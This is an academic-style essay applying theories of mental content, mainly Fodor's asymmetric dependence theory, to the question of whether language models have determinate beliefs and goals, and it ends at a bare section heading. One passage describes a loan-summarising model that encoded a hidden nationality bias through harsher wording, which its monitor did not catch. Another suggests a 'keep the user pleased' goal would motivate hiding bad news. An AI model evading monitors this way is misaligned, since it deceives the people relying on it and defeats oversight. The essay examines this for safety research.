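# Whether language models have determinate beliefs and goals: theories of mental content applied to trained models

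## What it would take for a model's beliefs and goals to be determinate

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users tend to explain a model's behavior as they would a person's, by what it believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an everyday example in which a programmer remarks that Gemini thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another, and decides to say so in the prompt and try again. Such explanations often work, but that leaves open whether anything about the model makes them correct and rival explanations wrong.

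Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes the beliefs and goals of people and animals determinate. A theory of mental content tries to explain why a thought is about one thing and not another. Many of these theories appeal only to causes, functions or behaviour, so one could in principle apply them to a language model without first deciding whether it has experiences.

### Content, attitude and determinacy

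The content of a mental state is what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* defines it as whatever a person says, thinks, believes, desires or hopes for. If Ana believes that it is raining, the content of her belief is that it is raining, and believing is her propositional attitude to that content. Ben can take a different attitude to the same content by wanting it to rain, and Clara can suppose it while she works out whether the match would go ahead. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the same encyclopedia, points out that we also evaluate beliefs and desires differently, judging a belief true or false and a desire satisfied or not.

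Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an account of an AI system has to recover both the content of its states and its attitude toward that content. A researcher who finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system cannot tell from this whether the content is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full content would not show whether the system has it as a goal, takes it as a description of the world or is only supposing it. Chalmers prefers the words "goals", "models" and "probabilities" to "desires", "beliefs" and "credences" because they carry fewer assumptions about minds. He is willing to apply them to a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70.

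Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Does a state of the model represent anything at all?
- If it does, what does it represent?
- Is the state a belief, a goal or something else?

For a state to represent anything, philosophers usually require more than a reliable connection with something in the world. The state must also play a suitable role in the system and be capable of being wrong. For example, someone who glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat is in a state that misrepresents the paper as a cat. Wet pavement after rain is merely an effect of the rain and can't misrepresent anything. Most theories of content address the further question of what a state represents.

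Whether a state is a belief or a goal depends on what the system does with it, and philosophers disagree about this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes representationalist views, which look for an internal representation that embodies the belief, and dispositionalist views, which define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour. A model could have states with definite contents and still have no beliefs if it didn't use those states in any consistent way.

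The content of a belief or goal is determinate if the facts fix one correct description of it, even if nobody can discover that description. Indeterminacy is therefore different from ignorance. The number on a card in a sealed envelope may be unknown, but it is still determinate. The exact metre at which a mountain ends and its valley begins is indeterminate, and no survey could find it, because no fact settles where the line runs.

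In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out what an imagined man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers applies the same problem to AI, starting from the system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Nobody will ever have all the facts about Karl, but a laboratory has nearly all the corresponding facts about a model and can rerun it on any input. If two descriptions of a model's belief still compete after researchers have studied these facts, missing data is a less likely explanation. Researchers may still not know what the model believes, because they may have every number without understanding what the numbers do, and there is no agreed theory for deriving mental content from such facts.

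In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) mention but do not pursue the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that no determinate fact settles how our concepts apply to them. Philosophers usually consider it a flaw in a theory of content if it leaves contents indeterminate. Bergman (2024) disagrees and tries to work out how much indeterminacy, and what kind, a theory can accept.

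### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program that computes with very large arrays of numbers. These numbers are set by training rather than written in by a programmer as rules. The software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. At this point "cat" has the same vector whatever words surround it. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

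After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot's answer is produced by repeating these steps many times.

A network's weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Chalmers relates this difference to an old distinction between standing attitudes and active ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is inactive. In a network, a standing belief like this would lie in the weights, while a judgement that someone is actively making would correspond to activations.

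During pretraining, the network processes text, often trillions of words, and computes probabilities for each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the world. Fine-tuning continues the training on sample conversations, on ratings that people or other models give to the answers, and on rewards for completing tasks.

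A network trained to predict text might come to track facts about the world because doing so helps it predict. Finding out whether it has requires studying the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts words, and so has no beliefs, because it was pretrained to predict them. This argument overlooks fine-tuning and treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does.

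### Reading and changing activations

One standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of what the model is processing. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds up the results.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in the 2024 version of their paper, illustrate this with the board game Othello and a simplified code for one square of the board: 1 for black, 0 for blank and −1 for white. In their illustration the code sits in a single number of the vector. Suppose instead that it is spread over two. Take an invented activation of three numbers, (1, 0.5, 2), and a probe whose training has produced the multipliers (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reading is

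0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.0

so the probe's answer is "black". The multipliers pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call such a direction or pattern a feature when they treat it as a candidate representation, here of the colour of the square. They can also search for features without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A researcher can then look at which texts make an entry active, and give it a label.

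An accurate probe is weaker evidence of what a model represents than it seems. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an Othello-playing model that stores only a list of the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and use them to calculate the colour of a square from that list. The representation of the board would then be in the probe rather than the model.

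An intervention tests for this by changing the activations directly. Subtracting twice the probe's direction from the vector above gives (−0.2, −1.1, 2). The new reading is −0.12 − 0.88 = −1.0, which stands for white. The rest of the network then runs on the altered numbers. If the moves it now predicts fit a white piece on that square, the model itself was relying on the direction. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a model they had trained only on lists of Othello moves. Their probes misclassified the state of a square only 1.7 per cent of the time, and their interventions shifted the model's predicted moves to fit the altered board.

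Together the two tests show that the state carries information about the board and that the model uses this information. Millière and Buckner add that the tests do not show that the state can be right or wrong about the board. Being right or wrong requires a standard of correctness, which has to come from a theory of what the state is about.

### Dogs, foxes and the links between

The simplest such theory holds that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose that seeing a dog puts a person's brain into a certain state, X, and that seeing a fox at an odd angle, far off or in poor light does too. We would like to say that X means *dog* and that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But X could instead mean *dog or fox*, in which case the person has made no mistake. Dogs and foxes both cause X on either interpretation, so the causes of X don't determine which interpretation is right. The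 American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, in 1984. It isn't limited to look-alikes, since a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" could also produce X.

An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This rules out the fox, but X might now mean *dog in good light*. The repair also leaves the distality problem unsolved. The causal chain from the dog to X includes the light that the dog reflects and the image on the retina. When a dog produces X in the ordinary way, so does a retinal image of a dog, and a theory has to explain why X is about the animal and not the image. Fodor's own answer gives priority to the cause on which the other causes depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no common agreement on any solution, and warns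 that proposals tend to reintroduce the notion of meaning without acknowledging it.

Both problems also arise for a model whose only inputs are text. Suppose researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is active on passages about dogs, and also on a story in which a frightened camper describes a fox as "some kind of stray". On one reading, the feature has the content *dog*, and its activation on the camper's story is an error. On another, it has the content *dog, or animal that someone describes as a dog*, and there is no error. Testing more passages will show more precisely what activates the feature, but a suitably extended disjunction will fit each new result.

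In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use the disjunction problem to challenge a well-known hypothesis that large models of different kinds converge on one shared picture of reality. The evidence for the hypothesis is that such models tend to group the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that two models can agree on these groupings without this determining what any state in either model represents.

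The distality problem gets harder when the input is text. The question about Fido is an unusual way for a person to start thinking of dogs, but a text-only model receives only words, so every cause of its dog feature is of that kind. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a causal chain still connects animals to activations, because cats cause people to write about cats and that text shapes the model. However, the feature could represent any of the many links in such a chain: the dog, what people believe about dogs, what they write about dogs, the word "dog", or the sort of text that is likely to come next. The chain also runs both through the training text, which traces back to real dogs, and through the current prompt, which may be pure invention. A theory based on present causes and one based on training history could therefore assign different contents to the same feature.

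Chalmers describes an experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network short descriptions of a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to read the locations of objects from its activations. A successful probe fits two contents equally well: *the key is in the chest* and *the text says that the key is in the chest*. If the text is mistaken, the first content is false and the second is true.

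Two descriptions can also fit the same cases but differ in grain, meaning how finely they specify a content. Smith and colleagues use the example of someone who gets to the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and Smith and colleagues doubt that any deeper truth picks out exactly one. Two descriptions can differ in grain even when it is impossible for one to be true without the other. Every glass of water is a glass of H2O, yet a child can believe that the glass holds water without believing anything about hydrogen.

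A feature that is active in conversations with children is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that the person typing is a child, or that the person who will read the answer is a child. Checking whether the feature is active when a parent types on a child's behalf would help show which description is correct. But if two descriptions agree on every text that anyone could enter, no list of activating texts can show which is correct. Only other evidence, such as how the model uses the feature, could do so.

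### Words and internal states

Whether a model's sentences mean anything is a separate question. The sign "%" means *per cent* because people have settled on using it that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, whereas causal theories try to explain the underived meaning that thoughts have. Some philosophers hold that a chatbot's word "dog" has its usual meaning because it comes, through the training text, from people who used it to talk about dogs. Others reply that reference requires an intention to refer, which a model may lack. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that model outputs have no meaning.

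Neither side of that dispute settles what the activations are about. Borrowed meaning would be enough to make the sentence "Paris is in France" true when a chatbot outputs it, whatever the chatbot's internal states. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a model could refer to things without intending to assert, persuade or deceive. An internal state might also have content that never appears in the output. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look for an answer to their question in the activations rather than the text.

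### Why determinacy matters in practice

We predict what people do from what they believe and what they want. According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often allows a good guess at the third. An animal's desires are seldom in much doubt, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and goals are usually both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same output.

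Suppose that the goals "give correct answers" and "give answers that the raters will approve" both fit everything a model did in training. They lead to different predictions only where the raters don't know the correct answer. If the model has a determinate goal, knowing it would tell us what to expect in those new cases. Otherwise, the weights and the prompt will still produce some behaviour, but we couldn't have predicted it from any statement of the model's goal.

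Whether a model has lied depends more directly on the content of its states. A lie here is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. In the example of the key and the chest, the model might output "The key is in the drawer". If it believes that the key is in the chest, the output contradicts its belief and may be a lie. But if its state represents only that the story puts the key in the chest, and the user has asked for a new version of the story, the output doesn't contradict that state.

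Strategic deception also requires a goal, since Smith and colleagues define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a training scheme that secretly favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been hiding something from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think that such cases are difficult at best to tell apart, and that for current models there may be no fact about which description is correct.

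The difference between a belief and a goal matters most to safety research. A system that represents a war may be reporting that one has broken out or working to start one, and Chalmers points out that this difference is crucial to assessing the danger. Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns systems that pursue goals in conflict with human interests, which, as Goldstein and Levinstein observe, assumes that the systems have goals. How the goal is described matters too. "Serve the user's interests" and "keep the user pleased" may fit the same record of helpful conversations, but only the second gives a model reason to hide bad news.

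## Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory

Jerry Fodor believed that beliefs and desires are real states inside people and that they cause what people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes one of his examples. A stranger in Arizona phones him in New York and invites him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor promises to be on the 3 p.m. flight, and days later they meet at an airport thousands of miles away. Ordinary talk of beliefs and desires was enough to predict the meeting, and Fodor considered such predictions more reliable than weather forecasts.

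Fodor held that everything real depends on the physical world. He expected physicists to put spin and charge on their final list of basic properties, but not aboutness. He concluded, in a line Boghossian quotes in *Naturalizing Content*: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Between 1984 and 1990 he tried to say what else it could be.

### From functions to dependence

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) said that a theory of representation should complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if ..." without using words for meaning, reference, belief or intention. This restriction rules out circular answers, such as saying that a thought is about dogs if its owner uses it to refer to dogs. Causation seemed a suitable basis for such a theory because causal relations are part of the natural world if anything is.

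Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" takes its title from the University of Wisconsin, where philosophers were doing much of the work on causal theories of content. Fodor argued that the versions by Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske could not explain error. Dretske, for instance, made content depend on a learning period, but Fodor objected that a fox seen during that period would have produced the same response as a dog. Fodor concluded that content depends on the natural functions of the mind's mechanisms. He accepted that, on this view, a belief formed while everything is working normally has to be true.

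A footnote in the paper separates this project from the question of determinacy. Even if someone found the right way to complete the sentence, more than one S might satisfy it for a given R. Fodor set that possibility aside to ask whether anyone could complete the sentence at all.

Fodor soon gave up on explaining content by functions. One of his reasons, in Boghossian's account, was that a person thinking about horses may start thinking about cows. No cow caused the thought of cows, yet nothing has malfunctioned. Fodor concluded that it is a mistake to look for circumstances in which only cows cause thoughts of cows, and that a theory should instead allow for many causes and identify an order among them. He published a theory of this kind in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content* (1990).

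### The three conditions

Fodor assumed that people think in an inner code, a language of thought, whose simplest symbols each express one concept. Let "dog", in quotation marks, stand for one such symbol, which physically might be the firing of certain neurons. The name is only a label, and the theory still has to explain why the symbol means *dog*. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it does so if three conditions hold:

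1. It is a law that dogs cause "dog"s.
2. If things other than dogs actually cause "dog"s, their doing so depends on the law about dogs, and the law about dogs does not depend on their doing so.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that removing the law about dogs would remove the others at that same moment.

These laws are looser than the laws of physics, so dogs need only cause tokens of "dog" often, not every time. Hilary Putnam, a critic of the theory, compares the laws in *A Theory of Reference* to a geologist's rule that one layer of rock lies below another, other things being equal.

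Suppose three things regularly cause tokens of "dog" in someone: dogs, foxes at dusk, and the question "What animal is called Fido?". If we remove one of these causal laws, the effect on the other two depends on which one we remove.

| Law removed | Effect on the other laws |
|---|---|
| Dogs cause "dog"s | Both of the others go too. The fox had its effect only because it passed for a dog, and the question only because "dog" was the symbol that dogs set off. |
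| Foxes at dusk cause "dog"s | The law about dogs stays. The person may simply have learned to recognise a fox by its tail. |
| The question causes "dog"s | The law about dogs stays. The person may have forgotten that Fido is a dog's name. |

The other laws depend on the law about dogs, which does not depend on them, so the symbol means *dog* and the fox has caused a mistake. The content *dog or fox* fails the same test. Once someone learns to recognise foxes, only dogs, of the two animals, still set off the symbol. But if dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too.

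These results depend on how one imagines removing a law. Robert Cummins works through an example with mice and shrews in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor. Both animals cause the symbol "mouse" by producing the same mousy look. Cutting the link between the look and the symbol stops both animals from causing "mouse", while cutting the link between one animal and the look stops only that animal. Neither cut produces an asymmetry if one treats the two animals alike. To get the result Fodor wants, one has to break the law about mice by cutting the link between the look and the symbol, but break the law about shrews by cutting the link between shrews and the look. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he finds it hard to believe that such a contrived condition explains why the symbol means *mouse*.

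Another of Fodor's formulations, which Boghossian quotes, replaces the two cuts with a single comparison between possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. "Cow" means *cow* if some world in which only cows cause "cow"s is closer to ours than any world in which other things cause "cow"s and cows don't. This helps with the shrews, because people could easily learn to tell them from mice, whereas mice would have to stop looking like mice for shrews to keep their effect while mice lost it. Fodor distrusted translations into possible worlds and used them only because he had nothing better.

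Fodor's theory requires that cats would still cause "cat"s if pictures of cats didn't. Putnam doubts that this kind of condition always holds. In the closest world where pictures of cats don't cause "cat"s, most people may have no idea what cats look like, and then cats might not cause "cat"s either. He suggests Fodor could reply that the law requires only that cats sometimes cause "cat"s. The law would then hold even in that world, because a few biologists would still recognise a cat.

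### Pavlov's bell

The third condition rules out dependences that are merely historical. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food and, after training, at a bell. The bell acquired its effect because food already had it, while food's effect never depended on the bell. If that were enough, the theory would imply that salivation means *food*. But salivation is not a thought, and a dog that salivates at a bell has not falsely judged that food is present. After training, the bell has its own connection with salivation. If food suddenly lost its effect, the bell would not necessarily lose its effect at the same moment, so the case fails the third condition.

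The condition also keeps the theory from assigning the wrong meanings to symbols learned in odd ways. Someone might come to apply "dog" to dogs only through watching foxes, but that shouldn't make the symbol mean *fox*. Cummins develops the problem with the example of a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are now so rare that she practises on shrews. She has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, yet Cummins thinks that her symbol means *mouse*, because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse. Fodor replies to such cases that a person's present dispositions determine what the symbol means, however the person acquired them. Cummins calls this rather ad hoc, and it is hard to see how it would help with Broomhilda, who is now disposed to respond to both animals in the same way.

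### Unicorns and plus signs

Fodor argues that "unicorn" can satisfy the first condition although no unicorn has ever caused a thought, because laws connect properties and a law can hold of a property that nothing has. It may be a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn"s if there were any, and the fact that stories and pictures cause "unicorn"s may depend on that law.

Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, reports an objection by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She imagines shunicorns, small zebras that look just like unicorns because they have a horn in the middle of the forehead. If "unicorn" means *unicorn*, the law connecting shunicorns to "unicorn" must depend on the law connecting unicorns to it, and not the reverse. But neither animal exists, and nothing makes a world with one of them closer to ours than a world with the other.

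Fodor can also say that "unicorn" is a compound of simpler symbols such as "horse" and "horn", which do have causes. Putnam's example of "witch" is hard to analyze this way. It can't be defined as "woman with magical powers", because people have credited many female saints with such powers without considering them witches. It is also unclear whether a law about witches could hold in other possible worlds, since Putnam suspects that the idea of real magic is incoherent.

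Arithmetic and logic raise a different difficulty. Addition is not an event or an object and doesn't cause anything, so "+" can't meet the first condition. For this reason causal theorists usually claim only that their conditions are sufficient, and Fodor's "if and only if" of 1984 became "if". A symbol that doesn't meet the conditions may get its content in some other way, perhaps from its links with other symbols, so the theory can't be used to show that a state has no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this restriction reasonable for abstract things such as numbers but ad hoc for unicorns, which would be ordinary physical objects if they existed.

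### Electrodes in the brain

The second condition covers every actual cause of a symbol other than the thing it means. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that some of these causes do not depend on that thing at all. If "cow" is a pattern of firing neurons, then well-placed electrodes could trigger it, and a blow to the head, a tumour or a hallucinogenic drug might too. If nearly every brain state can be triggered in this way, hardly any symbol satisfies the second condition.

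Uslu defends Fodor by arguing that such causes are only secondary. A drug can produce a thought of cows only in someone who already knows what it is like to see a cow, so the connection between cows and "cow" remains essential. But this dependence is historical, and the third condition rules out historical dependence. If cows stopped causing "cow" thoughts in someone this afternoon, a current through the same electrodes would still make the same neurons fire.

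The word "actually" in the second condition may offer a better defence. Most people never have electrodes in their brains, so electrodes do not actually cause anything in them. Robert Rupert, who proposed a rival causal theory in 1999, sets such cases aside in this way by counting only the encounters a person has really had. The defence works less well for people who do undergo the procedure. It would be strange if a patient's symbol met the conditions for meaning *cow* only until a surgeon switched on the current.

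### Barks, glimpses and other intermediaries

Dogs affect thought only through the senses. Suppose for simplicity that a single visual pattern on the retina links dogs with the symbol "dog". If the pattern stopped causing "dog", dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing "dog" while the pattern still caused it. The law that dogs cause "dog" therefore depends on the law that the pattern causes "dog", and not the reverse, so by Fodor's own test the symbol means the pattern.

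Fodor replies that no single pattern, or fixed list of patterns, plays this part. What people notice depends on what else they believe, and to someone with suitable beliefs the faintest whiff or glimpse of a cow can suggest a cow. Almost any stimulus could therefore play this part on some occasion, so the list of possible stimuli is open-ended, and Fodor denies that a simple symbol can mean an open-ended "this or that or ...". Boghossian doubts this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. If the reply works, only distant causes, such as cows and horses, remain as candidates for what the symbol means.

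This rules out the rival content, but it doesn't make the other laws depend on the law about dogs. A bark and a glimpse of fur can each cause "dog"s. A person who goes deaf loses the first connection but can still recognise dogs by sight, so the law about dogs doesn't depend on the law about barks. The laws about barks and glimpses don't depend on the law about dogs either, because if dogs fell silent and changed their appearance, recordings of barks and old photographs would still cause "dog"s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may be no fundamental law, meaning no law on which all the others depend. In that case, the three conditions don't assign the symbol any content.

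Comparing worlds gives Fodor a partial answer. A world in which dogs cause "dog"s but barks don't is close to ours, since people would only have to be deaf, while a world in which barks cause "dog"s but dogs don't is much further away. So each intermediary, taken alone, seems to depend on dogs. But Fodor's formulation requires a world in which only dogs cause "dog"s, and dogs can't affect anyone except through some intermediary that also causes "dog"s.

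Boghossian uses Fodor's point about background beliefs to argue against the theory. Someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, but believes there are no currawongs in Australia may take it for a magpie. Since almost any stimulus can lead to almost any thought given suitable beliefs, Boghossian argues that nobody could ever be sure of having described circumstances in which only magpies cause "magpie"s. In reply to a similar charge, Fodor had already said that his theory doesn't need such circumstances to be possible under the actual laws of nature. Boghossian grants this but thinks his objections still apply.

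### Jadeite and nephrite

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which at one time nobody could tell apart. Suppose someone at that time had a symbol "jade" that both minerals caused. If jadeite had stopped causing the symbol, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, because the person couldn't tell them apart. The dependence is symmetric, so the symbol doesn't meet the conditions for meaning *jadeite* or for meaning *nephrite*. It doesn't meet them for meaning *jade* either. Removing the law that jade causes the symbol would remove the laws about the two minerals, but removing either of those would also remove the law about jade.

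Fodor has a partial reply, because in 1990 he added the requirement that some occurrences of a symbol must actually have been caused by the thing it means. Boghossian illustrates the need for this with ABC, an imaginary substance found on Pluto. ABC is a different kind of stuff from water, but the difference shows only in gravity too strong for any human to survive. ABC would cause "water"s if anyone came across it, and no one could learn to tell it from water, yet "water" surely doesn't mean *water or ABC*. The new requirement excludes ABC because it has never caused a "water".

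The reply doesn't help with jade, since both minerals had often caused the symbol. Boghossian makes the same point by imagining traces of ABC in our lakes and rivers. He thinks ABC would then be an impurity in water, like iron pyrites in samples of gold, and would still not be part of what "water" means. Fodor accepts that, on his theory, a person must be able in principle to distinguish what a symbol means from anything else that has actually caused it, but he regards this as harmless. The added requirement also creates a problem for "unicorn", because no unicorn has ever caused a thought. Fodor therefore has to treat "unicorn" as a compound, and Boghossian sees no reason why every simple concept should have to apply to something.

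The same problem arises for things as common as cows. A contributor to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, points out that whatever natural relation a thought has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows. No one meets a cow without meeting its parts, and sharper senses would not separate the two. If removing either the law linking cows to the thought or the law linking cow parts to it would remove the other, asymmetric dependence cannot favour *cow*. Fodor had set aside this kind of indeterminacy in his 1984 footnote.

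### Whether the dependences presuppose meaning

Several philosophers, including Adams and Aizawa, have charged Fodor with tacitly assuming the meaning he is trying to explain. "Dog" is supposed to be a physical event in the brain, and many things should be able to cause such an event independently of one another. Fodor therefore needs to explain why foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the symbol means *dog* and that people associate foxes with dogs or mistake one for the other. But then the dependence holds because of the meaning, so it can't also be what gives the symbol its meaning.

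Fodor answered a closely related worry about how thoughts of protons come to correlate with protons. They do so through scientific inference, and inference depends on what thoughts mean. In a passage from *Psychosemantics* that Cummins quotes, Fodor replies that a theory of content needs only the reliable correlation between protons and "proton"s, which he can state without explaining how it comes about. One could say the same of the dependences. As long as they hold, and Fodor can state them without semantic words, it doesn't matter that a full account of the mechanism would mention meanings.

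Cummins thinks this identifies content without explaining it. He compares it with defining caloric, the heat fluid of early physics, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what caloric is. But Fodor's reply may be good enough for the question of determinacy. If the dependences hold and pick out one content, there is a fact about which content the symbol has, even if the theory doesn't fully explain it.

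Putnam's version of the charge is more damaging because it questions whether the dependences hold at all. If someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause "cat"s, he would ask which situation they had in mind. If they meant one where "cat" refers to something else, the question makes sense, but the theory then relies on the notion of reference it was meant to explain. Putnam adds that people who pretend to be soldiers also cause "soldier"s. For "soldier" to mean *soldier*, real soldiers must still cause "soldier"s in the closest world where pretenders don't. But as long as the word means *soldier*, people who claim to be soldiers will continue to cause it. The closest world where pretenders don't cause it is therefore probably one where the word means something else, and there real soldiers don't cause it either. Fodor could appeal instead to a world where people infallibly detect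 pretenders. Putnam replies that this world is very far from ours, and that the knowledge people would have in it already presupposes a language and the ability to refer.

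## Asymmetric dependence applied to a language model

Putnam objected that nobody knows which possible world to consider when asked what would happen if cats stopped causing "cat"s. Some questions of this kind are easier to answer for trained models, because their weights can stay fixed during an experiment. A researcher can block one connection inside the network, run the same text again and see which other connections remain. Fodor's conditions might therefore be easier to apply to models than to people.

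No published paper appears to have applied all three conditions to a language model. Landau and Keren start from Fodor's disjunction problem but go straight to theories based on function, and Goldstein and Levinstein define asymmetric dependence in a footnote to their discussion of causal theories. The application to a dog feature below therefore has no published defence or criticism.

### A dog feature and its causes

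Imagine a text-only model whose weights no longer change. Researchers have found a feature, F, that is active on nearly every passage about dogs. F counts as active when the reading along its direction passes a threshold. Its causes include:

- the word "dog", as in "The dog slept by the stove"
- descriptions without the word, such as "He barked at the postman and then fetched his lead"
- dogs themselves, when someone meets one and types a message about it
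- texts about other animals, such as the camper's story about a fox that looked like a stray

Fodor's first condition requires a law that connects F with whatever it means. The word and the descriptions easily meet this condition, since a researcher can insert them into a thousand passages and count how often F becomes active. Dogs themselves are a harder case. If a dog steals Maria's sandwich and she asks a chatbot whether bread is bad for dogs, that dog has caused F to become active. But most dogs never lead anyone to write a prompt, and many prompts about dogs aren't caused by any particular dog.

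In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers the suggestion that a model's states correlate with words, which in turn correlate with things. He sees a significant hurdle, because people so often talk about what is absent, past, merely possible or fictional. Fodor's law demands less than such a correlation, since it requires only that dogs cause F, other things being equal. The human version needs provisos too, because dogs cause "dog"s only in people who are nearby and paying attention. For the model, the proviso is that someone notices the dog and writes to the model about it. With that proviso, dogs arguably meet the first condition. They also meet Fodor's later requirement that the thing meant must actually have caused the symbol, because Maria's dog caused F.

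This changes how one should understand a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Williams retells. A very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. But coconuts do affect the octopus, because an islander who finds one may send a message about it. On Fodor's theory, the octopus has trouble meeting the second condition, which requires that the messages affect it only because coconuts do.

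### If people stopped writing about dogs

For F to mean *dog*, the effect of the word "dog" on F must depend on the effect of dogs on F. Suppose people stopped writing about the dogs they meet. Dogs would no longer activate F, but a page from an old novel containing the word "dog" still would, because the model's weights would be unchanged. If a researcher instead blocked every path by which text about dogs activates F, dogs would lose their effect too, because they can affect the model only through text.

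| Law removed | Does the word "dog" still activate F? | Do descriptions? | Do dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs activate F | Yes | Yes | No |
| The word "dog" activates F | No | Yes | Yes, through descriptions |
| Descriptions activate F | Yes | No | Yes, through the word |
| Text about dogs activates F | No | No | No |

The law about dogs depends on the law about text, but F could mean *dog* only if the dependence ran the other way. The last row also shows that neither the word nor the descriptions are fundamental, because each can lose its effect on F while the other keeps it. But all of them depend on the general law that text about dogs activates F, and that law survives the loss of any one of them. By Fodor's test, F therefore means something like *text about dogs*.

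This content also allows for error. If the camper's story activates F through the same words and connections as ordinary dog stories, its effect on F depends on theirs, and F has misclassified the story. F's error is about the kind of text, not the kind of animal, though the camper may have mistaken one animal for another.

One could object that the effect of text does depend on dogs, but only over time. If there had never been any dogs, people would have written almost nothing about them, and training would not have produced F. If people stopped writing about dogs now, a model trained in twenty years might lack F. Both claims are plausible, but the third condition excludes them because it requires the dependence to hold at a single moment. Pavlov's dogs kept salivating at the bell after food stopped following it, and trained weights likewise outlast the connection that produced them. Even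 if a company retrained its model every night, F would keep responding to the word "dog" until the next update.

Dropping the third condition would let the training history count, but it would also let too many other things count. F would also not exist if nobody had invented writing, or if people had seen dogs and formed no beliefs about them. Something would have to single out dogs from everything else needed to produce F, and theories based on function are attempts to identify it.

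People face a version of the same problem, since photographs would still cause "dog" thoughts if dogs vanished. The problem is worse for a text-only model because its links to the world depend on conventions that could change. If English speakers agreed to swap the words "dog" and "cat", a person's symbol for dogs would still respond to the dogs she sees. In the frozen model, the word "dog" would still activate F, although people would now be using it to talk about cats. Descriptions of dogs would also tend to activate F, because dogs would still bark and fetch. A sentence such as "The cat barked at the postman" might therefore activate both F and the model's cat feature, or neither strongly.

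Asymmetric dependence gives a less intuitive result when researchers know exactly what produces the symbols. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. This process moves between hidden states and produces visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The transformers' activations contained, in an orderly geometric arrangement, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. Asymmetric dependence favours the symbols as the content of these activations, even though it is natural to describe the activations as being about the hidden states. This is because the same symbols from any other source would affect the trained network in the same way.

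### Paraphrases, translations and pictures

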